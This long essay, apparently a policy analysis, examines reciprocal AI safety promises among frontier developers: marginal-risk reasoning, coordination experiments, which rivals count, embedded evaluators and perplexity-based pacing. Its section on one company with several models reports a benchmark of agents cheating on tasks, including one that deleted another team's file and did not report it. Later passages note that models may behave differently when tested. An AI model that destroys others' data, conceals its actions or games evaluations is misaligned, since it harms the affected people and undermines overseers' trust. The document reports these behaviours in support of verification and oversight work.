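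A careless rival is a better excuse for weakening standards when catastrophe is already likely. The harm from a lapse has to be multiplied by the chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe. That chance is about 95 percent in the example, but it would be only about 10 percent if the careless rival's risk were 90 percent. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, an online post attacking the marginal risk argument, described three developers who each have an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence, where whoever builds it first has a 90 percent chance of causing doom. The total risk is 89.3 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two, so the third adds less than 3 points.

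The post's author accepted the correction and said the original reasoning worked better for smaller risks. The author added that few developers would knowingly take such a large gamble, which would make their problem more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

The total risk also depends heavily on whether developers' flaws are independent. If the flaws overlap completely, a second careless developer adds no risk, and loss of control becomes a pure weakest-link case. The true figure is probably between the two columns, since developers use similar technology. If half of each careless developer's 5 percent risk came from a shared flaw, the total with two careless developers would be about 7.7 percent instead of 10.

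Overlap also means that several models could fail at once, leaving no safe one to help contain the others. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) notes a concern that AI agents built from the same components could share vulnerabilities. But of the papers it found connecting AI safety and AI ethics, only six dealt with how systems might fail together, so this research offers little help in choosing between the columns.

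The calculation also assumes that the other companies' behaviour stays the same. If one company's lapse encouraged the others to follow, as in the earlier example of three developers lowering their standards together, the total risk could rise towards 22.6 percent. A careful company's standards would then matter more than its share of the risk suggests.

### When a wrongdoer can choose any model

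The least careful developer has much more influence over deliberate misuse. Suppose one developer's model has no safeguards and gives an attacker a 10 percent chance of making a dangerous weapon. A second developer's model is equally capable, but its safeguards stop nine attackers out of ten, which reduces the chance to 1 percent. A sensible attacker would use the first model, so the attacker's chance is 10 percent whether or not the second developer keeps its safeguards.

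This changes if the careful developer's model is more capable. Suppose it would give an attacker a 30 percent chance of success without safeguards and a 3 percent chance with them. Removing the safeguards would then raise an attacker's best chance from the 10 percent offered by the rival's model to 30 percent. The developer could let up to a third of attackers through before its model became more useful to them than the rival's, but loosening the safeguards further would increase the danger. Comparing the two models therefore requires measuring what attackers can get from each despite its safeguards, not just listing the safeguards.

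Attackers may not know which model is easiest to abuse, or may already have an account with a particular company. Attackers with access to several models might also combine them. Williams and colleagues cite research on this problem and note that two models with slightly different abilities could do more harm together than either could alone. Misuse is therefore usually a weaker-link case, and a careful developer's safeguards keep some of their value even when a rival has no safeguards.

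Harm to ordinary users also depends on how many people use each model. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or worsens someone's mental illness harms its own users, who didn't seek out the least guarded model. If a careless company has 10 million users and a careful one has 500 million, the careful company would expose fifty times as many people by dropping the same safeguard.

### When the best developer matters most

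If one AI developer's model finds a flaw in widely used software and its maker fixes it, everyone who installs the fix is safer, however careless other AI developers are. A reliable way of detecting deception in AI models could also help the whole industry. In such cases, the most capable and public-spirited company can do a lot of good without waiting for others to reciprocate. Hirshleifer's result suggests that other companies will often leave the work to that company.

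Published safety methods are better-shot cases because they protect people only if other developers use them, and those developers are less likely to adopt a method that delays their releases.

The value of such work gives some support to Anthropic's argument for staying near the frontier, but it is hard to decide how much risk to accept in order to stay there. Suppose one of the four careful developers in the earlier calculation does research that halves the worst developer's risk to 2.5 percent. If it has to let its own risk rise to 1 percent to keep up, the total still falls, from 5.4 to about 3.8 percent. If its own risk rises to 5 percent, the total instead rises to about 7.7 percent. A company can hardly know these numbers in advance, and it has a strong commercial reason to be optimistic about them.

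### The marginal risk argument, threat by threat

How well a developer can excuse its own model by pointing to its rivals' models depends on how the danger arises.

| Threat | What mainly determines the danger | How good the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, when a rival's unguarded model is equally capable | The least guarded model | Sound while that model remains available |
| Misuse, when the developer's own model is more capable | The model most useful to attackers after safeguards | Sound only up to the help the rival's model already gives |
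| Theft of a model no better than one anybody can download | The public model | Mostly sound |
| Harm to ordinary users | How many people use unsafe models | Weak |
| Loss of control | The developers' combined risks | Weak, unless flaws overlap heavily or catastrophe is already likely |

The third case is the easiest to accept, because nobody needs to steal a model that is already freely available. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU Code of Practice appears to let developers compare their models with open ones when deciding how much security they need, but the Code is less clear about whether they can do this for other safeguards.

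Biological research shows how easily people can carry the argument too far. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low, though they would worry more about a new pathogen. *marginal risk is bs* argues that a laboratory with a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each month doesn't become acceptable because a second laboratory is just as careless. The arithmetic supports this, since two such laboratories have a combined risk of 1.99 percent a month if their accidents are independent. If another laboratory already has the virus, theft from the first matters less, but a leak is no less likely.

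Anthropic's policy partly reflects this difference. For AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and might carry out sabotage, the company expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry. For models that could help create new biological weapons, it promises much less than it recommends. Yet its rule on marginal risk, which requires extra disclosure when the industry's risk is high, doesn't limit the argument to misuse. Anthropic could also use the argument to defend releasing a model that it might lose control of, although the argument is usually much weaker in that case.

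The choice of baseline can also make the argument misleading. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that already includes the riskiest available models. The second baseline allows small increases in risk to add up, as described earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model adds to the risk from existing tools. This is reasonable if "existing tools" means search engines and textbooks, but much less so if it includes recently released models.

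Even a sound marginal risk argument can lead to a bad result. Suppose two developers have equally capable models without safeguards, so an attacker has a 10 percent chance of success with either. Each developer can truthfully say that adding safeguards to its own model alone would not lower that chance. But if both added the safeguards described above, the chance would fall to 1 percent. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but the rival's risk here is avoidable if the rival would add safeguards too.

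Reciprocal commitments have the most to offer when overall safety depends on the least careful developer, because neither developer achieves much alone and each has a good reason to act if the other does. But with loss of control, a company that cares about the danger has nearly as much reason to be careful when its rivals are careless as when they are careful. It might still try to influence them by threatening to lower its own standards if they lower theirs, but carrying out the threat would add almost as much risk as if it alone had lapsed.

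### How people behave when the lowest effort counts

Even when everyone would gain from higher standards, each may hold back for fear that somebody else will. The best-known tests began with van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In every round, each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned in dollars

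0.60 + 0.20 × (the group's lowest choice) − 0.10 × (the player's own choice).

Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. Nobody could profit by undercutting the others, so this was a stag hunt with more players and more choices, and people only had to trust one another to choose 7.

None of the seven groups of 14 to 16 people ever had a lowest choice above 4, and from the fourth round on the lowest choice was 1 in every group. Pairs who stayed together did much better, and 12 of 14 reached 7. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from this experiment and several later versions of it.

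| Group size | Groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round five | Lowest choice was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The payoffs help explain why group size matters so much. If a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to choose one or the other, 7 is the better choice only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that *all* the others will choose it. In a pair, the player must be 50 percent sure that the other person will choose 7. In a group of five, the player must be about 84 percent sure of each of the others, and in a group of fifteen, about 95 percent sure.

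This is much easier when effort costs less. If each step cost 2 cents instead of 10, a player in a group of five would need to be only about 56 percent sure of each of the others. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost entirely, players quickly reached the best outcome. But *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reports that players returned to low choices when the cost was restored, even though they had just seen one another succeed.

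### What lifts groups out of low effort

Devetag and Ortmann surveyed the experiments that followed and concluded that this kind of failure was probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups did better when members could communicate, dealt with the same people repeatedly, or had less to lose by trying. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) were less optimistic, noting in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* that groups of more than seven had almost never settled on the best outcome.

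Talking beforehand only sometimes gets everyone in a group to choose the highest effort. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which groups of nine announced their intended choices before each round. Everyone chose the maximum every time in only one of the eight groups. In the paper's own experiment, a recommendation to choose the highest effort worked if the groups stayed the same and the organisers also read it aloud, so that everyone knew the others had heard it. When the organisers reshuffled the groups after each round, only a bonus for good performance worked.

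Some players also try to lead. In *Leading to efficient coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked players what they expected the lowest effort in their group to be, and many regularly chose more than that. They appeared to be accepting a slightly lower payoff to encourage the others to choose more effort, much as Amodei hopes a careful developer can lead others to raise their standards.

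Weber had more success by starting with small groups. Groups that began with 12 people never got their lowest choice above 1. Other groups started with two people and grew slowly to 12, and newcomers could see how the earlier rounds had gone. Several of these groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some reached 7. When newcomers couldn't see the group's history, the advantage disappeared.

The largest improvement came from letting people choose their partners. Riedl and colleagues tested groups of 8 and 24 in which two players interacted only if both agreed to. Careful players refused to interact with careless ones, who soon raised their effort so that they would be accepted again. Before long everyone was choosing an effort of 7 and interacting with everyone else, even in the groups of 24. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues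 (2017) also got large, successful groups by letting people leave their group and letting groups merge.

### What carries over to AI developers

A group of five to ten frontier developers would be about the same size as the groups that usually failed when their members couldn't talk. But developers can talk, they face the same rivals for years, and their employees move between companies. These are good reasons to expect them to do better than those groups, at least on a shared safeguard that each company already wants.

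The experiments leave out the temptation to be the only careless firm, which exists in the prisoner's dilemma. Developers also value safety differently, so, as with Varian's two companies, trust can raise safety only to the level that the most reluctant developer is willing to accept.

Excluding careless companies would also protect the others much less than dropping a partner protected players in Riedl and colleagues' laboratory experiment. Once players dropped a partner, that person's low effort no longer reduced their earnings, but developers would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by an excluded company's model.

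It looks more promising to start with two or three developers, who could adopt a common safeguard, keep a public record of their compliance, and admit others later. Weber's results suggest that newcomers should be able to see that record before they join. But in his experiment, people outside the group couldn't affect anyone's payoff. For misuse where the least guarded model matters most, the founding developers might get little benefit until the careless developers joined, while still paying for the safeguard.

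## Which rivals should count

A developer that promises to be careful if all its relevant competitors are careful has to decide which competitors are relevant. Its choice of these "reference rivals" can determine whether the promise binds it always, sometimes or never.

Anthropic has set itself a duty to match careful competitors, but it doesn't say how soon a rival must be expected to develop a highly capable model in order to count. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the duty applies and will have to use its judgement.

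### Five developers and eleven definitions

Suppose an industry has five developers. A, B and C are careful. D is careless and keeps its best model, which is about as good as theirs, for its own use. E, which is in China, is also careless and publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and alter them. The scores below come from an imaginary capability test on which the best models gain 3 points a month. By that measure, E's released model is five months behind A's.

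| Developer | Careful | Share of computing power | Annual revenue | Best released model | Best internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30% | $60 billion | 100 | 108 |
| B | Yes | 25% | $50 billion | 98 | 106 |
| C | Yes | 20% | $40 billion | 96 | 104 |
| D | No | 22% | $5 billion | 90 | 107 |
| E | No | 3% | $1 billion | 85 | 86 |

A has promised to comply if all relevant competitors do. In the next table, a score of 110 stands for a level at which models become seriously dangerous. The last column shows the results if D becomes careful. E has no such column because people who download its models can remove any safeguards E adds.

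| Which rivals count | Rivals | In force now? | In force if D becomes careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | B, C, D, E | No | No |
| At least 10% of computing power | B, C, D | No | Yes |
| At least $20 billion in revenue | B, C | Yes | Yes |
| Released model within 5 points of the best | B, C | Yes | Yes |
| Released model within 15 points of the best | B, C, D, E | No | No |
| Any model, released or internal, within 5 points of the best | B, C, D | No | Yes |
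| Keeps its weights private | B, C, D | No | Yes |
| Based in a democracy | B, C, D | No | Yes |
| Already has a model at 110 | None | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally |
| Expected to reach 110 within three months | B, C, D | No | Yes |
| Expected to reach 110 within nine months | B, C, D, E | No | No |

A could honestly choose any of these definitions. It is bound under three of them and would be bound under five more if D changed its practices. Under the other three, it stays free as long as E publishes weights.

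A's promise gives D a reason to change only if D's conduct affects whether A is bound. If B, C and D count, D can bring A's safeguards into force by becoming careful. If only B and C count, the promise may still stop those two from backsliding, but D can ignore it. If E counts too, A is never bound, so the promise gives D no reason to become careful and does not deter B or C from dropping their safeguards.

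Under the definition that leaves A with no rivals, no careless competitor can release A from its promise, so the promise, read literally, binds A. A might not have intended that. Anthropic covers this case with a separate duty that applies when it is in the lead.

### Computing power, revenue or test scores

A threshold based on computing power would leave out many Chinese developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an analysis that put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027.

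Yet Chinese models remain close to the best American ones. The Decoder reports that Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, the use of American computing power in foreign data centres, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also describes how Chinese companies work to get more performance from the chips they have. So a developer can be a serious competitor with a fraction of the leaders' computing power.

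It also matters whether the threshold is a fixed amount or a share of the total. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, a fixed threshold would soon include companies that had fallen well behind the leaders.

Revenue is easier to audit and roughly indicates what a company can afford to spend on safeguards, but it is a poor measure of danger. D earns a twelfth of what A earns, but its internal model is only one point behind A's.

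Capability tests come closest to what matters, though which rivals count depends on the test. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a developer must be ahead on to lead in AI, by how much, and for how long. A company could be ahead in programming and behind in biology, so it would make sense to tie a safeguard against biological weapons to rivals' abilities in biology rather than their overall scores.

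### Models that stay inside the company

If only released models count, D looks like a laggard and A is bound, but counting internal models as well makes D a careless leader and frees A. Internal models can clearly be dangerous. Anthropic's risk reports cover some of the models it uses only internally, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Counting only released models also rewards secrecy. *America First*, an online essay, openly speculates that American companies could keep their lead by slowing the release of new capabilities while slowing internal progress much less. If they did, they would count as having slowed down under a promise based on released models, even though the risk of losing control of an internal model would keep growing.

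### Models that anyone can download

E should count even though it is five months behind, because a model can be dangerous without being the best. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

E also can't take back a model it has published, even if E later becomes careful. The old model counts forever under a definition based on a fixed level of danger, but it stops counting as other models improve if the definition is based on distance from the best model.

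It is probably best to choose the reference rivals separately for each safeguard. A can reasonably count E as a rival when deciding on a filter against misuse that E's model already makes possible, but not when deciding on precautions against losing control of A's own model. "Open-weight" and "Chinese" are also different categories, since Nvidia, an American company, publishes open-weight models too.

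### How far democracies can slow down

In a passage quoted by Berkowitz, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian countries, above all China. If they slow down more, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

David Sacks and other critics replied that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Leavy (2026) took a similar view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Both sides count China as a rival, but Amodei would give up some of the American lead for safety, whereas these critics want to keep it. In November Amodei answered that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted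 rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous.

Estimates of the US lead over China are hard to compare. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described the lead as shrinking. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, though a Chinese state newspaper has a reason to favour a small number. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

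These figures don't necessarily conflict. A 3 percent gap takes nine months to close if the best score rises by a third of a percent a month, but one month if it rises by 3 percent a month. The lead is probably several months, with nine near the top of the range.

Nine months is less time than Amodei wants. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" would let developers greatly reduce the risk. But tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. Some of China's capability comes from its own chips, talent and data. The rest comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes, and would presumably grow more slowly if American progress did.

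American companies can gain more time for safety work if Chinese progress depends partly on theirs. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and drop to half speed. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 18 months. American companies make nine months' normal progress in that time, so they gain nine months for safety work, as Amodei's limit implies. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, Chinese developers slow to three-quarters speed. The lead then lasts 36 months, and American companies gain 18 months. In general, a lead of *L* months allows a delay of *L*/*h* months, where *h* is the share of Chinese progress that would continue if American progress stopped.

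Nobody has measured *h*. *America First* cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what lay behind a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and calls it plausible that slowing American companies would slow open models elsewhere. The formula may also be too generous, because Chinese developers could keep copying American models that are already public, which might let them catch up but wouldn't put them ahead.

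### A promise that lasts as long as the lead

Developers could make their promise depend on their lead over rivals outside the agreement. Suppose A, B, C and D agree to slow down while they are ahead of E. An evaluator finds that one of them first released a model five months ago that scored as well as E's best released model does now. If they decide to keep two months of that lead in reserve, they can work at half speed for six months before reaching the reserve, provided E's progress doesn't depend on theirs.

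The evaluator then measures again every month. The promise lasts longer if E has slowed down too, and ends sooner if E has sped up. Safeguards that don't delay anything stay in place either way. Anthropic's duty when it is in the lead works a little like this, but it depends on a "significant" lead, which is much vaguer than two months. With a number, rivals know in advance what would end the promise, and a developer that speeds up at that point hasn't broken it.

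The weak point is measuring the lead. If the estimate of five months could be wrong by three in either direction, the true lead might be only two months, and a cautious group would have no spare time. The lead also depends on whether internal models count, since A's best internal model is about seven months ahead of E's. The measurement is also easy to manipulate, because a signatory that wanted to speed up could hold back its best model to make the lead look smaller, and E could train a model to do well on the test.

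### One company, several models

Under the definitions so far, a whole company is either careful or careless. Test results published in December 2026 suggest that this is often too crude. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The figures below come from the tracker and from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

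| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Various | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |

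Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 54.8 points apart, more than the 50.1 points between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. Anthropic's two Opus models differ by 10 points, while its best models are only 3.3 points behind OpenAI's best.

If a reciprocal promise counted a rival as careful when its agents cheated less than 10 percent of the time, Google would pass with Gemini 4 Neon but fail with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out six days earlier. Anthropic would pass with Opus 5.5 but fail with Opus 5, so in both cases whoever chose which model to judge by would decide whether the promise was in force.

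Which model to test depends on the danger. For misuse, it is the one most useful to attackers. For harm to ordinary users, the measure should be an average weighted by how much people use each model. If Gemini 3.8 Flash handled 80 percent of the work and Gemini 4 Neon the rest, the combined rate would be about 52 percent, and with the shares reversed it would be 19 percent. For loss of control, the most capable model probably matters most, even if the company hasn't released it.

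A cheating rate is also a poor measure of a company's overall care. The results are imprecise, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Other tests rank the models differently, and Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. One of the open-weight models cheated less often than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but that result doesn't show how the model would behave after someone altered it.

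### Fixed, formula-based and opt-in lists

A fixed list of named companies is the clearest way to define rivals, but it goes out of date the fastest. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, so a list drawn up a year earlier would probably have omitted it. Fixed lists are also easy to exploit. A company that doesn't want to be bound can insist that the list include a rival that will never comply, and a careless company can later move its most dangerous work to a partner that isn't on the list.

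A formula can cover new companies as they appear, but companies can manipulate whether they meet it. A developer could stay just under a computing-power threshold by distilling a rival's model, or deliberately do badly on a capability test. It might do this to avoid scrutiny or, if it is careless about safety, to keep its rivals bound by their commitments. A careless developer that wanted its rivals released from those commitments would exaggerate its abilities instead.

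Under an opt-in list, only companies that join count, so E can't release A by being careless. Joining could also make safeguards cheaper. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry's most capable models, members of a credible safety regime would have to guard their models' weights only against outsiders, not one another. But an opt-in list tends to attract companies that are already careful, and it puts little pressure on D. A careless company might also join so that its next lapse would release everyone else. The members would need entry conditions and a way to expel a company without ending their own duties.

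A formula that produces a published list, say every six months, seems the best compromise. Companies would know who was on the list between updates, and a newcomer could be missed for only a few months. The members could add an emergency procedure for a sudden arrival like DeepSeek.

### Who decides

If A itself decides which rivals count, it can choose the 5-point band when it wants to look committed and the 15-point band when it wants to be free of the commitment. It also knows its internal models better than anyone else does. Anthropic currently makes this judgement for itself but doesn't think that is the best arrangement. It wants third parties to decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems, while sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Until governments take this on, it suggests voluntary review by independent bodies such as auditors and standards organisations.

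A standards body could write the formula, although the companies covered would probably supply much of its expertise and might bargain over every threshold. An auditor could apply the formula using confidential information, but it would need some independence from its clients, which is difficult in a small market. Gray Swan, for example, pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A regulator could demand information from D if D were in its country, but it would have no such power over E.

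It would be sensible for a standards body or regulator to set the formula in advance and for a separate auditor to apply it. They would also have to decide how to classify a developer that refuses inspection. If refusal counts as carelessness, D can release A from its promise by refusing inspection. If it doesn't, D can be careless in private while A remains bound.

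## Can rivals see whether each other comply?

A developer that breaks a reciprocal promise in secret loses nothing, because its rivals can respond only to breaches they discover. The longer a breach takes to discover, the harder it is to deter, as the earlier calculation on detection delays showed. How much an AI company can learn about a rival's safeguard depends mainly on whether it affects a released product.

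### What competitors can observe

Developers can see each other's release dates and published model reports. They can also open an account and test a competitor's released model. If a rival removed a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, Anthropic's staff could probably find out within days.

Developers would have far more trouble finding out how a rival trained its model, how many people worked on the model's safety, or whether the rival was already running a better model internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes one such internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic considers it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and intends to keep it for internal use. Rivals know it exists because Anthropic wrote about it. OpenAI also can't count the employees Anthropic moved to safety work in November or check what they are doing.

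Tests of released models also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face hack, because that failure arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The argument is sound, although Apollo Research has an interest in making it because it works as an evaluator inside AI companies.

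Anthropic agrees that outsiders can't see enough. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Such figures would help rivals if every developer published them, but each company would still be reporting on itself.

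### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in companies, with access like an employee's. They would check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. He called embedding them the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

Anthropic had a team from METR at work by October 15, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can make METR remove some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent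 chez Anthropic* (2026).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

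The evaluators' lack of authority is a serious objection to Amodei's comparison with the government supervisors inside banks. It matters less for a reciprocal promise, because the evaluators can tell Anthropic's rivals the truth without being able to stop Anthropic. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a bad report, rivals would probably notice. The social ties between METR and Anthropic are a bigger problem, because a competitor that suspects METR of going easy on Anthropic won't rely on its reports.

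OpenAI has partly kept Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these but argues that they don't amount to the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives each team access to some internal resources, depending on what its assessment needs. METR's first alignment assessment, for instance, covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An evaluator assigned to a single training run probably wouldn't come across a model that nobody had mentioned, though one with an employee's access might.

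Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which should at least make readers cautious.

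It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI has embedded evaluators. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, so four major competitors have accepted the same outside evaluator at least once.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much difference extra access makes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's claims about automated research, using some material that Anthropic had not made public. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

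The October review covered a different danger, that models might pursue goals of their own in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers did not have an embedded evaluator's access, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

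Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view.

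Even with METR's review, that competitor couldn't tell whether Anthropic was keeping its safety promises, because a model that isn't capable of doing much harm can pose little risk even if the company's safeguards are poor.

METR had much wider access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers most need to know whether Anthropic is complying, but without the evidence they have to rely on METR's judgment. METR was allowed, though, to say when the missing evidence mattered to its findings.

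Wider access also left some questions unresolved, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. If rivals' own duties had depended on whether Anthropic crossed its threshold for automated research, they would have had to decide how to respond to METR's finding that it "plausibly" had.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Developers would have less to interpret if they all measured their models in the same way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reading a document one small piece at a time typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the chance rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity,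 called the loss, which can be below 1. Lower is better for both measures.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, in effect a joint pledge not to pass each limit until they understood their models' behaviour well enough and had better ways to monitor it. He didn't say where the first limit should be, but he published OpenAI's own scores, even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models.

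Perplexity reflects better methods as well as more computing power. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it was a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Anthropic matched the other company's disclosure within two weeks. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saying he was "responding in kind." Outsiders still can't tell from the two curves which company is ahead, because each developer measures loss on its own code. They can compare how quickly the scores fall, but not the scores themselves.

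Kaplan's larger objection was that loss measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. The table gives Anthropic's published examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A higher score on Anthropic's capability index means a more capable model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
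| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to let loss fall below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic also warned that a company could change its score by adjusting how it set up training or formatted the test. Such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous.

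Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that capabilities among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies, a year's normal progress would take nearly two years under a cap. That delay would be worthwhile, but it would probably be shorter in practice because companies would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

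### What a shared measure would need

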